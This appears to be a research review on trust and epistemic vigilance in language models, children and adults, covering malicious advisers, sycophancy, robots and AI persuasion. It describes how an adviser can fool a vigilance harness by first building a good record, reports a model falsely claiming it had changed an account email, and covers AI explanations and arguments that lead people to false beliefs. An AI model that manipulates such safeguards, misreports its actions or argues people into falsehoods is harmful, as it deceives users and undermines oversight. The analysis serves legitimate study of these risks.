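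Both thresholds weight all errors equally. If installing a virus is instead ten times as bad as missing a good tip, the harness is worth using once about 4.5% of advisers are malicious.

But a designer could also withhold the advice from the agent altogether.

| What the designer does | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent read the advice | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Adds a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
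| Uses the harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Withholds the advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |

On these figures, the harness is the best of the four only if between 32% and 39% of advisers are malicious, and its lead there is less than half a point. Below that range the agent should simply read the advice, and above it the designer should withhold it. The warning is never the best choice. There are only 24 cases, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, and because each task counts equally, one website case affects the average as much as two and a half cases from the other tasks. Still, at its main setting the harness seems to protect the agent mostly by ignoring the adviser. The results for code and listings at $\tau=0.5$ are more promising.

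An adviser can also deceive the harness by first building a good record. Suppose an adviser gives three recommendations that the model rates at 1, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.94. The adviser then recommends something that the model rates at −0.47, which lowers $\lambda$ only to 0.92. That is still above 0.71, so the harness follows advice that the model has just rated as harmful. A designer could prevent this by rejecting any action with a negative rating, whatever the adviser's record.

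### Telling right users from wrong ones

Users also give testimony, often by insisting that the model has made a mistake. Many tests count how often a model then abandons a correct answer, so a model that never admitted an error would get a perfect score.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models on both kinds of disagreement. For each model, they selected up to 150 questions it consistently got right and up to 150 it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to each question in the first group and the right answer to each in the second. The user disagreed plainly, claimed expertise, cited a textbook, or just kept repeating the answer.

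They analysed the results with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be the share of right users to whom the model concedes, and $F$ the share of wrong users. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

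A $d'$ of 0 means the model concedes equally often to users who are right and users who are wrong, and a higher value means it distinguishes between them better. A negative $c$ means it concedes readily to both.

When users kept repeating themselves, Ministral 3 14B, for example, conceded to 69% of those who were wrong and 92% of those who were right. These shares correspond to z-scores of 0.50 and 1.39, so $d'$ is about 0.9 and $c$ is about −0.9. If half of such users are right, only 57% of the model's concessions are correct, since $0.917/(0.917+0.693)=0.57$.

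| Model and pressure | Concedes to wrong users | Concedes to right users | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, repetition | 21% | 83% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| Ministral 3 14B, repetition | 69% | 92% | 0.87 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cited textbook | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise, told to re-check | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |

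A model can have a high $d'$ without recognising good corrections, because it may have been less sure of its wrong answers from the start. Basta and colleagues also warn that the questions it got right and those it got wrong may differ in difficulty. When the user only asked Ministral 3 14B to double-check, it changed 11% of its correct answers and 39% of its incorrect ones, for a $d'$ of 0.91. Having the user keep repeating an answer made the model much more likely to change its own answer, but didn't improve its choice of when to do so.

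The user cited real textbooks when right and invented ones when wrong, so a model that knew the literature could have used the citations to tell the two cases apart. But compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling when the user was right. More forceful wording had little effect, though the two GPT-6 models conceded less often when the wording was stronger.

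Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to treat mere insistence or claimed status as a reason to re-check an answer, not to change it. With this instruction, GPT-6 Luna almost stopped conceding to wrong users who claimed expertise, but it also rejected many more valid corrections (last row of the table). Its change in $d'$ is well within the margin of error. Only Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones, and part of its improvement came from having conceded to almost everybody before.

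The same models were much firmer when the user wanted them to break a rule. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made an unauthorised change, including Llama, which had abandoned correct answers in at least 96% of conversations under pressure. Ministral 3 3B made most of its unauthorised changes after users claimed authority, giving in to 36% of such claims. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the verified users and falsely told another fifth that it had changed their address.

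Much of the difference is probably because a support agent could decide by reading one trustworthy message, while a model answering a hard question had only its own reasoning to rely on. However, all the support conversations came from one template.

### Statistics that cannot be right

A model can also judge testimony by its content. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, an analyst estimated from 2,400 customers that 75% would stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. An honest interval for that sample extends about

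$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2400}}\approx1.7$$

percentage points either side, from 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst would have needed about eight million customers for the interval he reported.

When a model saw this claim alone and had to review its statistics, it almost always identified the flaw. (The models did much worse on a subtler error in a marketing example, which none of them caught more than 23% of the time.) When they had to combine the four sources into one estimate, they seldom used this ability. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

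$$\frac{\text{model's estimate}-\text{others' average}}{\text{analyst's estimate}-\text{others' average}},$$

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. Adding valid statistics to a description of the analyst's method increased his influence. Adding impossible ones increased it by about 74% as much, when they should have reduced it.

Some models doubted the analyst's impossible interval but trusted him anyway. In one conversation, the other sources put the figure at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called his interval suspicious, but decided to give his analysis significant weight and planned an estimate of 52–55%. The middle of that range gives the analyst an influence of 0.86. The five models whose reasoning was visible expressed doubts about the interval in only 12–29% of cases, and they still endorsed the analyst in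 roughly half to three-quarters of those.

Pradhan and Goley say that prompting produces "blanket skepticism", but their figures are a little more encouraging. A checklist of the exact errors to look for cut the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28 when his statistics were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. The checklist also reduced GPT-5.4's trust more for impossible statistics than for valid ones, but it increased Qwen 32B's trust in both. It is unrealistic, though, because its writer has to know the errors in advance.

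They then looked inside two of the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. When the models saw one claim alone, a probe trained on one subject could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. When the models were combining sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models may therefore not have been checking the numbers while combining sources, though the probes could have missed a more complicated signal. If they weren't checking, examining each source in a separate query, as the vigilance harness does, might help here too, but Pradhan and Goley did not test that.

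### Motives and unspoken assumptions

Language models can take account of an adviser's motives when those motives are plain. Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues studied this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), with three of the researchers who worked on the model of human vigilance. According to *Under the Influence*, they found that models may weigh incentives optimally in controlled settings but begin to do this less well with realistic material such as online advertisements. An advertisement seldom states what its author earns from a sale, so the model has to infer the motive before it can allow for it.

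A speaker may also convey a false belief without asserting it. Suppose someone asks which vitamins to take now that they have stopped their antibiotics early. The question presupposes that stopping was safe, and a listener who only recommends vitamins accepts that presupposition. Linguists call this accommodation, and it usually helps conversation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use accommodation and a lack of epistemic vigilance to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On this account, a model that would call a belief false if asked about it could still leave it unchallenged when a user only presupposes it.

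Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, claim to have largely solved the problem of motives in teaching. They report that when prompts are based on a Bayesian model of a teacher's intentions, language models' judgements correlate with people's at 0.958. This result is not safe to rely on, because the main text does not describe collecting any human judgements of the tutoring scenarios. It also presents learning curves, even though the method only changes the prompt, and includes unexplained passages on fraud detection and computer networks.

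Even a label can act as advice. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight older models play a game in which they chose between baskets of partly hidden prizes. One basket, usually a good one, sometimes carried the label "default". The models were much more responsive than people to such nudges, and this often helped them. The default raised people's average score from 161 to 175, and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180. Four of the models earned identical scores when the default was offered, which is what would happen if they always accepted it. The same habit would have lowered their scores if someone had put the label on the worst basket.

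### Whether training on approval makes models credulous

Robinson and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made models credulous. A model that has become sycophantic towards its user might go along with an adviser too.

This explanation fits the experiments in which users push for a different answer better than the others. A user who wants a safe download will not approve of a virus, so a model that optimized only for the user's approval should reject the malicious adviser. The analyst with the impossible interval is not the user either, so the model gains no obvious approval by siding with him. Pradhan and Goley propose a different cause for models siding with the analyst. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with one another, so a model that learns from published text can treat a technical style as a sign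 of quality and has little need to check the numbers.

Training on approval also can't be enough by itself to make a model give way to users. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences, yet when users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna abandoned 7% of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 97%. Llama then followed the account rules without a lapse, so whatever makes it give way on answers does not make it obey every request.

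A simpler possibility is that models learn to act on most of the text in front of them because they were usually meant to during training. The adviser experiment supports this a little. Warning agents that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the 41 points they had lost, so part of the loss came from what they expected of the adviser. Separating these explanations would require testing one model on the same tasks at several stages of its training, before and after it learned from human preferences, with both malicious and benevolent advisers.

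## Measuring children's trust in robots and AI systems

Children now learn from robots, voice assistants and chatbots as well as from people. To measure how much children trust these machines, researchers have adapted experiments on trust in people. In the usual selective-trust procedure, a child chooses between two people, one of whom has named familiar objects correctly and the other incorrectly. In the adapted version, a robot replaces one or both of the people, often Nao, a talking humanoid robot 58 cm tall.

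### What the procedure can show

As in the experiments with people, the child usually chooses whom to ask about a new object and then whose answer to believe. A child can ask one informant and believe the other. Mao (2025), in *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, tested 107 Chinese children aged four to six, who heard a person and a Nao robot disagree about object names, physical science, life science and mathematics. In physical science, the children were inclined to ask the robot even when it had been inaccurate, but they believed the person. Children may ask a robot just because talking to it is more fun, so whom a child asks is weak evidence of whom the child believes.

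A forced choice can also hide general distrust. Suppose one child expects an accurate robot to be right 90% of the time and an inaccurate person 30% of the time. If the child chooses in proportion to these figures, they will choose the robot $0.9/(0.9+0.3)=75\%$ of the time. Another child, who expects 30% and 10%, will also choose the robot 75% of the time, despite believing neither informant. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving each child a single informant and recording how often the child accepts what it says.

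If children choose between an accurate robot and an inaccurate person, those who pick the robot may care about accuracy or may just like robots. To tell which, experimenters also have to test children with an accurate person and an inaccurate robot, or with a robot and a person who are both accurate.

### Accuracy and the kind of informant

In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018), 102 three-year-olds learned the names of new objects from a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines. They trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, especially if they thought the devices had psychological agency, meaning they could think and choose for themselves. The Psychologist, a magazine that covered the version published in 2020, reports that the researchers measured this by asking children whether, and how much, the robots could choose to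 move and think for themselves. The researchers also asked about perceptual experiences, such as feeling pain or being scared, but the magazine reports that trust was linked to beliefs about thinking and making decisions. This link is a correlation, and children who paid closer attention to the labels might also have been readier to talk about a robot's mind.

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, Li and Yow (2024) showed 120 Singaporean children aged three to five a single informant, either a robot or an adult, who named familiar objects correctly or wrongly. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. When the labels were wrong, older children treated the robot and the person alike, but younger children trusted the robot less than the person. Their earlier conference report,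 *Do children really have a trust bias?*, described this difference for the whole group and suggested that preschoolers' bias towards believing people may not readily extend to robots.

On this evidence, the younger children judged the inaccurate robot more sensibly than the inaccurate person. Three-year-olds in the sticker game kept believing an adult who had lied to them several times, but young children seem less forgiving of machines.

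*People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether children would rather learn from an accurate robot or an inaccurate person. A Nao robot named familiar objects correctly, while a person named them incorrectly. Canadian three-year-olds then accepted new names from the two equally often, while five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot. The pattern was the same in new groups of children when Cozmo, a robot that does not look human, replaced Nao.

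The three-year-olds may have split evenly because a preference for people cancelled out a preference for accuracy. This seems more likely than that they hadn't noticed who was right, because Brink and Wellman's three-year-olds could tell an accurate robot from an inaccurate one. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) supports this explanation. The study used informants that did not speak, including robots with few signs of agency. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent person, while five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot.

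One experiment fits this account less easily. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed videos of a robot and a person to 111 children aged three to six. In the videos, either the robot, the person or both were reliable. Children preferred the reliable one, and favoured the robot when both were reliable. According to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, the preference for the robot was stronger in younger children. Older children leaned more towards the person, especially when only the person was reliable.

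The older children's choices are consistent with children caring more about accuracy as they get older. The younger children's preference for robots is harder to reconcile with Baumann and colleagues' three-year-olds, who were no more likely to believe an accurate robot than an inaccurate person. The videos may have contributed to the preference for robots, because a robot on a screen is more novel than an adult on a screen. But Li and Yow's younger children didn't favour robots even when the robots were accurate, so researchers can't yet say which kind of informant three-year-olds prefer when both have been right.

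### When a reliable partner starts making mistakes

In all of these experiments, the informant's record was fixed before the test began. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) followed trust as the record changed. In this study, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played an online guessing game with a partner, either a woman or a Nao robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the player picked a name, and the game showed who was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

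After each mistake, the partner said "oops I made a mistake", the same with an apology, or "haha I told you the wrong one", depending on the group. With two kinds of partner and three responses, there were six groups of 28 children and six of 28 adults. The table gives the range across groups. A player who picked names at random would agree with the partner 33% of the time.

| What the partner had done so far | Children who followed it | Adults who followed it |
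|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| Four right, one wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Four right, two wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Four right, three wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children followed a partner they knew nothing about, and they initially trusted a robot as much as a woman. They forgave one mistake, but their trust fell sharply after the second. Simple counting can't explain this drop. A learner that starts with no idea how accurate the partner is and counts every round equally would still follow the partner after four right answers and two wrong ones, because it would expect the next answer to be right with a probability of $5/8$. The children must have given more weight to the recent mistakes, which was wise because the partner had stopped giving right answers.

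Six- and seven-year-olds were the most sceptical. The rate at which they followed the partner fell by 45 percentage points between the first five rounds and the last three, compared with 33 points for adults. Four- and five-year-olds were in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school treat a word game as a test of their ability and so are choosier about whom to believe, while preschoolers may just be playing.

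Among the six- and seven-year-olds, an apology helped a robot more than a person. Their odds of following an apologetic robot were about three times their odds of following an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues think that these children expect people to apologise out of politeness, but take a machine's apology as sincere. The estimate comes from an exploratory analysis and is very imprecise (95% interval 1.1 to 10). If the result holds up, it should worry anyone who wants children's trust to depend on accuracy, since a designer can make a robot apologise without making it more accurate.

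### Trust in knowledge and trust in goodwill

A child may believe what a robot says without thinking it means well, or the reverse. *Does your robot know?* (2021), a paper about children who ask robots for information, warns that children who trust a robot don't necessarily trust its information. It also notes that children often try to please adults in interviews and questionnaires, so their behaviour may be a better measure of trust than their answers.

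Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) tried to separate social trust from competency trust in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, which combines 52 results from 20 studies. They define social trust as the belief that a robot will keep its word, and competency trust as the belief that it is capable and reliable. Researchers had mostly measured social trust by whether children told the robot personal things or thought it could keep a secret. The team asked whether children trusted robots with more human-like bodies or behaviour more in either sense.

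The estimated effect of human-like features on competency trust depends on the analysis. When competency trust was analysed alone, these features raised it by 0.17 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. When competency and social trust were analysed together, the same features significantly lowered competency trust by 0.26 standard deviations. No reliable effect on social trust was found, whether it was analysed separately or jointly.

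One result looks especially doubtful. In the analysis of competency trust alone, children trusted robots that made errors more than robots that didn't, by 1.8 standard deviations. This figure comes from three results in two studies, and the meta-analysis describes one of those studies as finding that a robot lost credibility after giving a wrong hint. In the combined analysis, the effect of errors was only 0.2 standard deviations and no longer significant.

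Small samples are the underlying problem. The studies that compared separate groups had 34 to 40 children on average, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting effects as small as the ones the meta-analysis estimated. A study would need about 500 children in each group to have an 80% chance. The experiments on accuracy were also far smaller than that, so a finding that children trust robots and people equally may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

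Older children seem to distinguish a knowledgeable robot from a kind one. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 95 American children aged six to nine four robots that differed only in colour. The researchers told the children that one robot could think, remember and make choices, another could feel love and tell nice from mean, a third could feel hunger and pain, and the last could do none of these. The children rated each robot from 0 to 3.

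| What the robot could supposedly do | How nice it is | How much the child would like to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Think and remember | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| Feel emotions | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Feel hunger and pain | 2.21 | 1.86 |
| None of these | 1.48 | 1.27 |

Children found the emotional robot significantly nicer than the others, but they were no more eager to learn from it than from the thinking one. Only children aged eight and over clearly preferred to learn from the thinking robot rather than the hungry one. In a further experiment, children trusted the thinking robot over the emotional one on factual matters but not on social ones. However, the children knew about the robots only from the experimenters' descriptions, and real robots can display emotions that they don't have.

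These results complicate Brink and Wellman's finding that belief in a robot's agency is associated with selective trust. Flanagan and colleagues found no such link in four- to seven-year-olds, whose trust in the robot depended instead on whether they thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions. In Mao's experiment, children who were better at reasoning about human and artificial minds were less likely to favour an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. Mao interprets this as caution, but it was caution towards the better informant.

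### Whether a robot can mean to mislead

Children seem less likely to suspect a robot than a person of giving wrong answers on purpose. In a study by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, children judged that an unreliable person was acting on purpose, but they did not judge the same of an unreliable robot.

Children will accept that a robot has bad intentions if it announces them. In the guessing game, children were more likely to say that their partner meant harm if it boasted about giving the wrong answer. After two such mistakes, with robot and human partners combined, the odds that children followed a boastful partner were less than a third of the odds for one that had merely admitted a mistake. Only two of the 28 children paired with the boastful woman followed her suggestion. About nine would have done so by guessing, so the children were treating her suggestion as evidence that the answer was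 something else. Children followed the boastful robot about as often as they would by guessing, but the difference between the robot and the woman was not statistically significant.

The model of knowledge and intent predicts that children who think robots can't intend to mislead will trust an inaccurate robot more than an inaccurate person. In the model's simplified form, with four possible labels and priors of 0.6, one mistake lowers the learner's confidence in a person's next label to 0.14, partly because the person might be lying. If the learner is certain that a robot is helpful, the same mistake lowers confidence in the robot's next label only to 0.25, the chance of a lucky guess.

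Li and Yow's younger children did the opposite. They may have seen a person's mistake as a slip, but a machine's mistake as a sign that it was broken and would keep making mistakes. Some children in the guessing game did say that the robot gave wrong answers because it was broken. The model would need to include this possibility before anyone could use it to predict children's trust in machines.

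Children also respond to how a robot treats others. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), children aged eight to ten watched a robot either share LEGO bricks or keep them. They then played a game with it in which both players gain by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone loses out. The 58 children who had seen it share cooperated more than the 58 who had seen it keep the bricks, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. This doesn't prove that they thought the robot was kind, because they could have just expected it to repeat its earlier behavior.

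### Where children trust robots too much

*Does your robot know?* says that children tend to overtrust robots and can be swayed by superficial features, such as whether a robot is pretty or nice. *A trustworthy robot buddy for primary school children* reports that most children trusted a robot the first time they met it, regardless of its intonation or whether its voice was male or female. Humour seemed to reduce their trust.

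Trusting a new robot can be reasonable. In the guessing game, a child who followed an unfamiliar partner in the first round was right, whereas guessing gave only a one-in-three chance. Trust becomes overtrust when the child keeps believing the robot despite good evidence that it is wrong.

Vollmer and colleagues (2018) gave children a task from the 1950s in which the player sees four lines and has to say which two are obviously the same length. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*, children were right 87% of the time on their own, but only 75% of the time when a group of robots gave wrong answers. If the robots caused the whole drop, they led children to miss about one in seven of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

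The children could see the lines for themselves, so they had better evidence against the robots than most children in the labelling experiments had against their informants. The number of robots may explain why they went along with them anyway. Preschoolers also side with a majority of people, but robots that run the same program can all make the same mistake, so a child who treats three of them as independent sources will be far too confident in their answer. The children may also have known the right answer and given in to social pressure.

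The labelling experiments make it easy for children to distrust the robot. It calls a familiar object by the wrong name several times in a row, or a buzzer sounds after each mistake. Five-year-olds who then reject the robot show that they can use clear evidence of unreliability, but children seldom get such evidence when they ask a machine about something unfamiliar.

### Voice assistants and chatbots

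Older children look for facts from machines without bodies, such as search engines and voice assistants. The psychologists Judith Danovitch and Lauren Girouard-Hallam have studied how children judge voice assistants and the internet. Flanagan and colleagues draw on their work to argue that preschoolers use technology more for entertainment than for information, and that children become more aware in the first years of school that it can inform them. They add that children may assume search engines and voice assistants are more reliable than people because these tools have access to more information. They also note that children's trust in a machine varies with the kind of knowledge it offers, such as personal or moral knowledge.

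This last distinction is sensible, because a voice assistant is likely to be right about the capital of Peru but not about what a child's best friend had for lunch. It is harder to apply to chatbots, which will answer either question fluently. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) review 70 studies of language models in education and warn that students may mistake fluency for reliability. Their review covers learners in general, but a child who knows less about a subject is even less likely to spot a well-written mistake.

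*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) examined how children judge chatbots they had designed and built. The researchers interviewed the children, asked them to evaluate one another's chatbots, and scored each design against a rubric. Children talked about a chatbot's confidence, openness, rules and personality as working together to make it trustworthy. Some seemed to judge a chatbot by whether it did its job rather than whether its answers were correct.

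Middle school students trusted their chatbots more than the design scores justified. High school students' trust was more conditional and matched the scores better. The difference may not be due to age, because the two groups also had different settings, schedules and lessons. The scores came from a rubric that measured design quality, so a high score didn't guarantee correct answers. Still, the younger students trusted the chatbots too much even though they had built them themselves.

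Telling children what a machine lacks can lower their trust in it. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested this with 144 children aged eight and nine in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. Children who learned that a Nao robot lacked human psychological capacities saw it as less human and trusted it less than a control group did, but felt just as close to it. Closeness could matter if it leads a child to keep asking a robot for advice.

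Lower trust isn't always an improvement, however. Warning language models about a possibly malicious adviser made them reject good advice as well as bad, and a warning could have the same effect on children. A lesson about AI helps if it makes children reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without making them reject as many of its right ones. A drop in average trust can't show whether the lesson helped, because the average combines children's responses to right and wrong answers.

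## Measuring adults' trust in AI systems

Counting how often adults follow an AI system has the same drawback as averaging children's trust, because it mixes right answers with wrong ones.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two people each accept 80 of its answers and reverse the other 20.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | User's final score |
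|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Second user | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

The first user scores $76+16=92$, because reversing a wrong answer makes it right. The second user accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, so she can't tell them apart. She would have scored higher, 80, by accepting everything. Only the first user shows appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

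When the advice is a number, researchers often measure the weight that people give it:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who thinks a shelf can hold 60 kg, hears an AI say 100 and settles on 90 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. If the true limit is 95, the advice cut the error from 35 to 5. If the limit is 70, it raised the error from 10 to 20. The weight is the same in both cases, so an experimenter also has to know how accurate the advice was.

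### Following robots and avoiding algorithms

Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged emergency. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and it did this badly for half of the participants. Smoke then filled the corridor. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, so its earlier mistakes made no measurable difference.

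Studies of forecasting seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether people trust algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better, which they called "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, a pattern they called "algorithm appreciation".

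These two results conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments turned against the algorithm after seeing it make errors, while people in the later experiments generally had no record of errors to judge it by. Someone who asks a language model an unfamiliar question usually has no such record either.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Users have to judge a language model's answer largely by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

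A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. These probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o. People's ratings were higher for the correct one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

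People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included many hard questions to cover every level of model confidence, and the two models got only about half of them right. Someone used to easier questions would look overconfident in the models on this test. But the difficulty of the questions can't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

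Longer explanations made the problem worse. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when the model stated only the answer and how sure it was. The extra length didn't help them spot errors. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

Those explanations came from models meant to answer correctly. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations that support the wrong answer. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on whether the statement was true and could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some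 participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

A wrong verdict from the AI raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and giving a reason raised it by another 0.32. For example, the AI supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood by describing a bus tour that the organisation had supposedly announced. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and lowered it further when the AI gave a reason.

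The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do. Danry and colleagues base this on how much people's ratings changed, which isn't a fair comparison if people start out leaning towards the truth. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only 1 point when the AI confirms it, but can lower it by 3 when the AI denies it. They also hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The finding that giving reasons makes wrong verdicts more persuasive is more reliable, because both groups in that comparison saw wrong verdicts.

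The paper also mislabels one of the trivia examples it prints. It classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results given here come from the headlines.

People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of a false headline. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was illogical, meaning that the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. But checking the logic does not protect people from an invented fact that would support the conclusion if it were real.

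### Arguments for true and false claims

Unlike a one-line explanation, a chatbot can answer a person's objections as they arise. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so a model that argued for one was nearly always giving bad advice.

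| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The changes are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o, people moved about as far towards a falsehood as away from one, so on average they behaved like the second user in the worked example. During one conversation, a participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour.

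Truth had an advantage in two respects. First, arguments against a theory produced more of the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Second, far fewer people said they would share a post supporting a theory after hearing it rebutted, but hearing it defended did little to increase the number who would. Costello and colleagues measured this with mock posts, so participants' real reputations were not at risk.

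In the first two experiments, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a conspiracy. As worded, a later analysis of all four experiments found the reverse for people's overall evaluations, so this result needs checking. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the model was promoting the conspiracy or debunking it.

The models could mislead people with few false statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points. It could select true claims that suggested a false conclusion, like the investigator who reports only the flattering facts about a drug.

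A chatbot can also make far more claims in one conversation than a person can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had good reason to try hard, including debaters who could win £1,000. The persuaders chatted by text with members of the public about British policy, for a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group shifted people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

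| Persuader | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No single human persuader in the first two studies, including the debaters, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

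When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

These people may not have been overtrusting the AI. A policy question may have no correct answer, and someone who hears more good arguments has reason to change their mind. But people hardly noticed false claims, which is worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

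The AI also influenced behaviour. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

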